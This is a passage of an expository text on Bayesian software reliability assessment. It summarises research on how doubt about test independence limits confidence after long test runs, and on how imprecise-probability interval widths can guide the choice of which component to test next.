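Long test records can also be counterproductive. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) considers an assessor who thinks her tests are probably independent but isn't sure. The model has two unknowns, the pfd and the probability λ that a failure is followed by another. If λ equals the pfd, the tests are independent. If λ is 1, every test has the same result as the first, so a controller with a pfd of 0.001 has a 99.9% chance of passing any number of them.

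The assessor states a full prior for the pfd and her probabilities that the tests are positively or negatively correlated. Salako and Zhao then find the smallest confidence she can have that the pfd is at most 1 in 10,000. The table below applies their formula to a 5% doubt that the tests are positively correlated and one of their priors, which starts with 63% confidence.

| Successful tests | Confidence if the tests are certainly independent | Worst-case confidence with 5% doubt |
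|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 86% | 79% |
| 22,000 | 96% | 83% |
| 100,000 | more than 99.99% | 65% |
| 1,000,000 | more than 99.99% | 17% |

The worst-case confidence peaks at about 22,000 tests and then falls towards zero. If the tests were independent, a million successes in a row would be surprising even for most controllers with a pfd below 1 in 10,000, but not if every test were effectively the same test. A longer run of successes therefore makes it more plausible that the tests are repeating each other. In practice, this might mean that the tests are too easy or that the test rig misses failures.

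Doubt about negative correlation has no visible effect, because failures are so rare under the requirement that it hardly matters whether one makes another less likely.

An assessor who treated independence as certain would get a narrow interval and could miss this problem, while a wide interval gives her a reason to check her tests. The decline also depends on the prior assigning zero probability to the system being fault-free. Salako and Zhao report preliminary results in which a nonzero probability brings the cautious answer much closer to the ordinary one. If the assessor gives fault-freeness a probability of one half and keeps the rest of the prior and the 5% doubt, the worst case approaches 91% instead of zero, because a fault-free controller would pass a million tests of any kind. A convincing proof can therefore make a long test record more valuable.

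### Width as a guide to the next test

If an interval's width shows what an assessor doesn't know, it should help her decide what to find out. Aughenbaugh and Herrmann (2008), in *A Comparison of Information Management using Imprecise Probabilities and Precise Bayesian Updating*, tried this on a simple invented system that fails if component A fails or if components B and C both fail. The designer can run at most 12 tests and must choose which components to test.

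One argument against a uniform prior is that it doesn't distinguish between knowing nothing about a component and having found, through careful analysis, that every failure probability is equally likely. More research, such as asking a colleague who knows more, is worthwhile in the first case but may be wasted effort in the second.

In their first comparison, a precise analysis started with average failure probabilities of 0.15 for A and B and 0.55 for C, with much less evidence about B. A accounted for 48% of the variance in the system's failure probability, B for 46% and C for 2%, so A and B seemed about equally worth testing. The imprecise analysis allowed averages of 0.15 to 0.20 for A, 0.15 to 0.55 for B and 0.55 to 0.60 for C. Before any tests, the system's average failure probability was between 0.220 and 0.464, an interval 0.244 wide.

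| Component given all 12 tests | Interval if every test succeeds | Greatest width any result could leave |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.145 to 0.397 | 0.252 |
| B | 0.160 to 0.278 | 0.149 |
| C | 0.182 to 0.332 | 0.311 |

Testing B narrows the interval whatever the results, while 12 successes for A widen it slightly. Testing C may also narrow it, but if C fails often, the uncertainty about B matters more and the interval can widen. The precise analysis could not show these differences because it had only one average for each component.

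In a second comparison, C was as reliable as A. The precise analysis then attributed 90% of the variance to A and only 6% to B, and testing A did reduce the variance most. But testing only B guaranteed a width of at most 0.104, compared with 0.110 for testing only A, and splitting the tests equally between A and B could reduce the width to 0.069. The designer therefore learned something from the width that she had not learned from the variance, but she still had to decide which of the two to reduce.

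That choice depends on how the answer will be used. If the regulator will accept the system only when its upper probability is low enough, the designer should choose the tests most likely to bring it below the limit, even if another plan would narrow the interval more. Aughenbaugh and Herrmann left out the economic value of the information and treated every test as equally expensive. They also did not test whether designers who look at interval widths make safer products. A precise Bayesian could calculate which test has the highest expected payoff, but would need a single prior for B, the component the designer knows least about.
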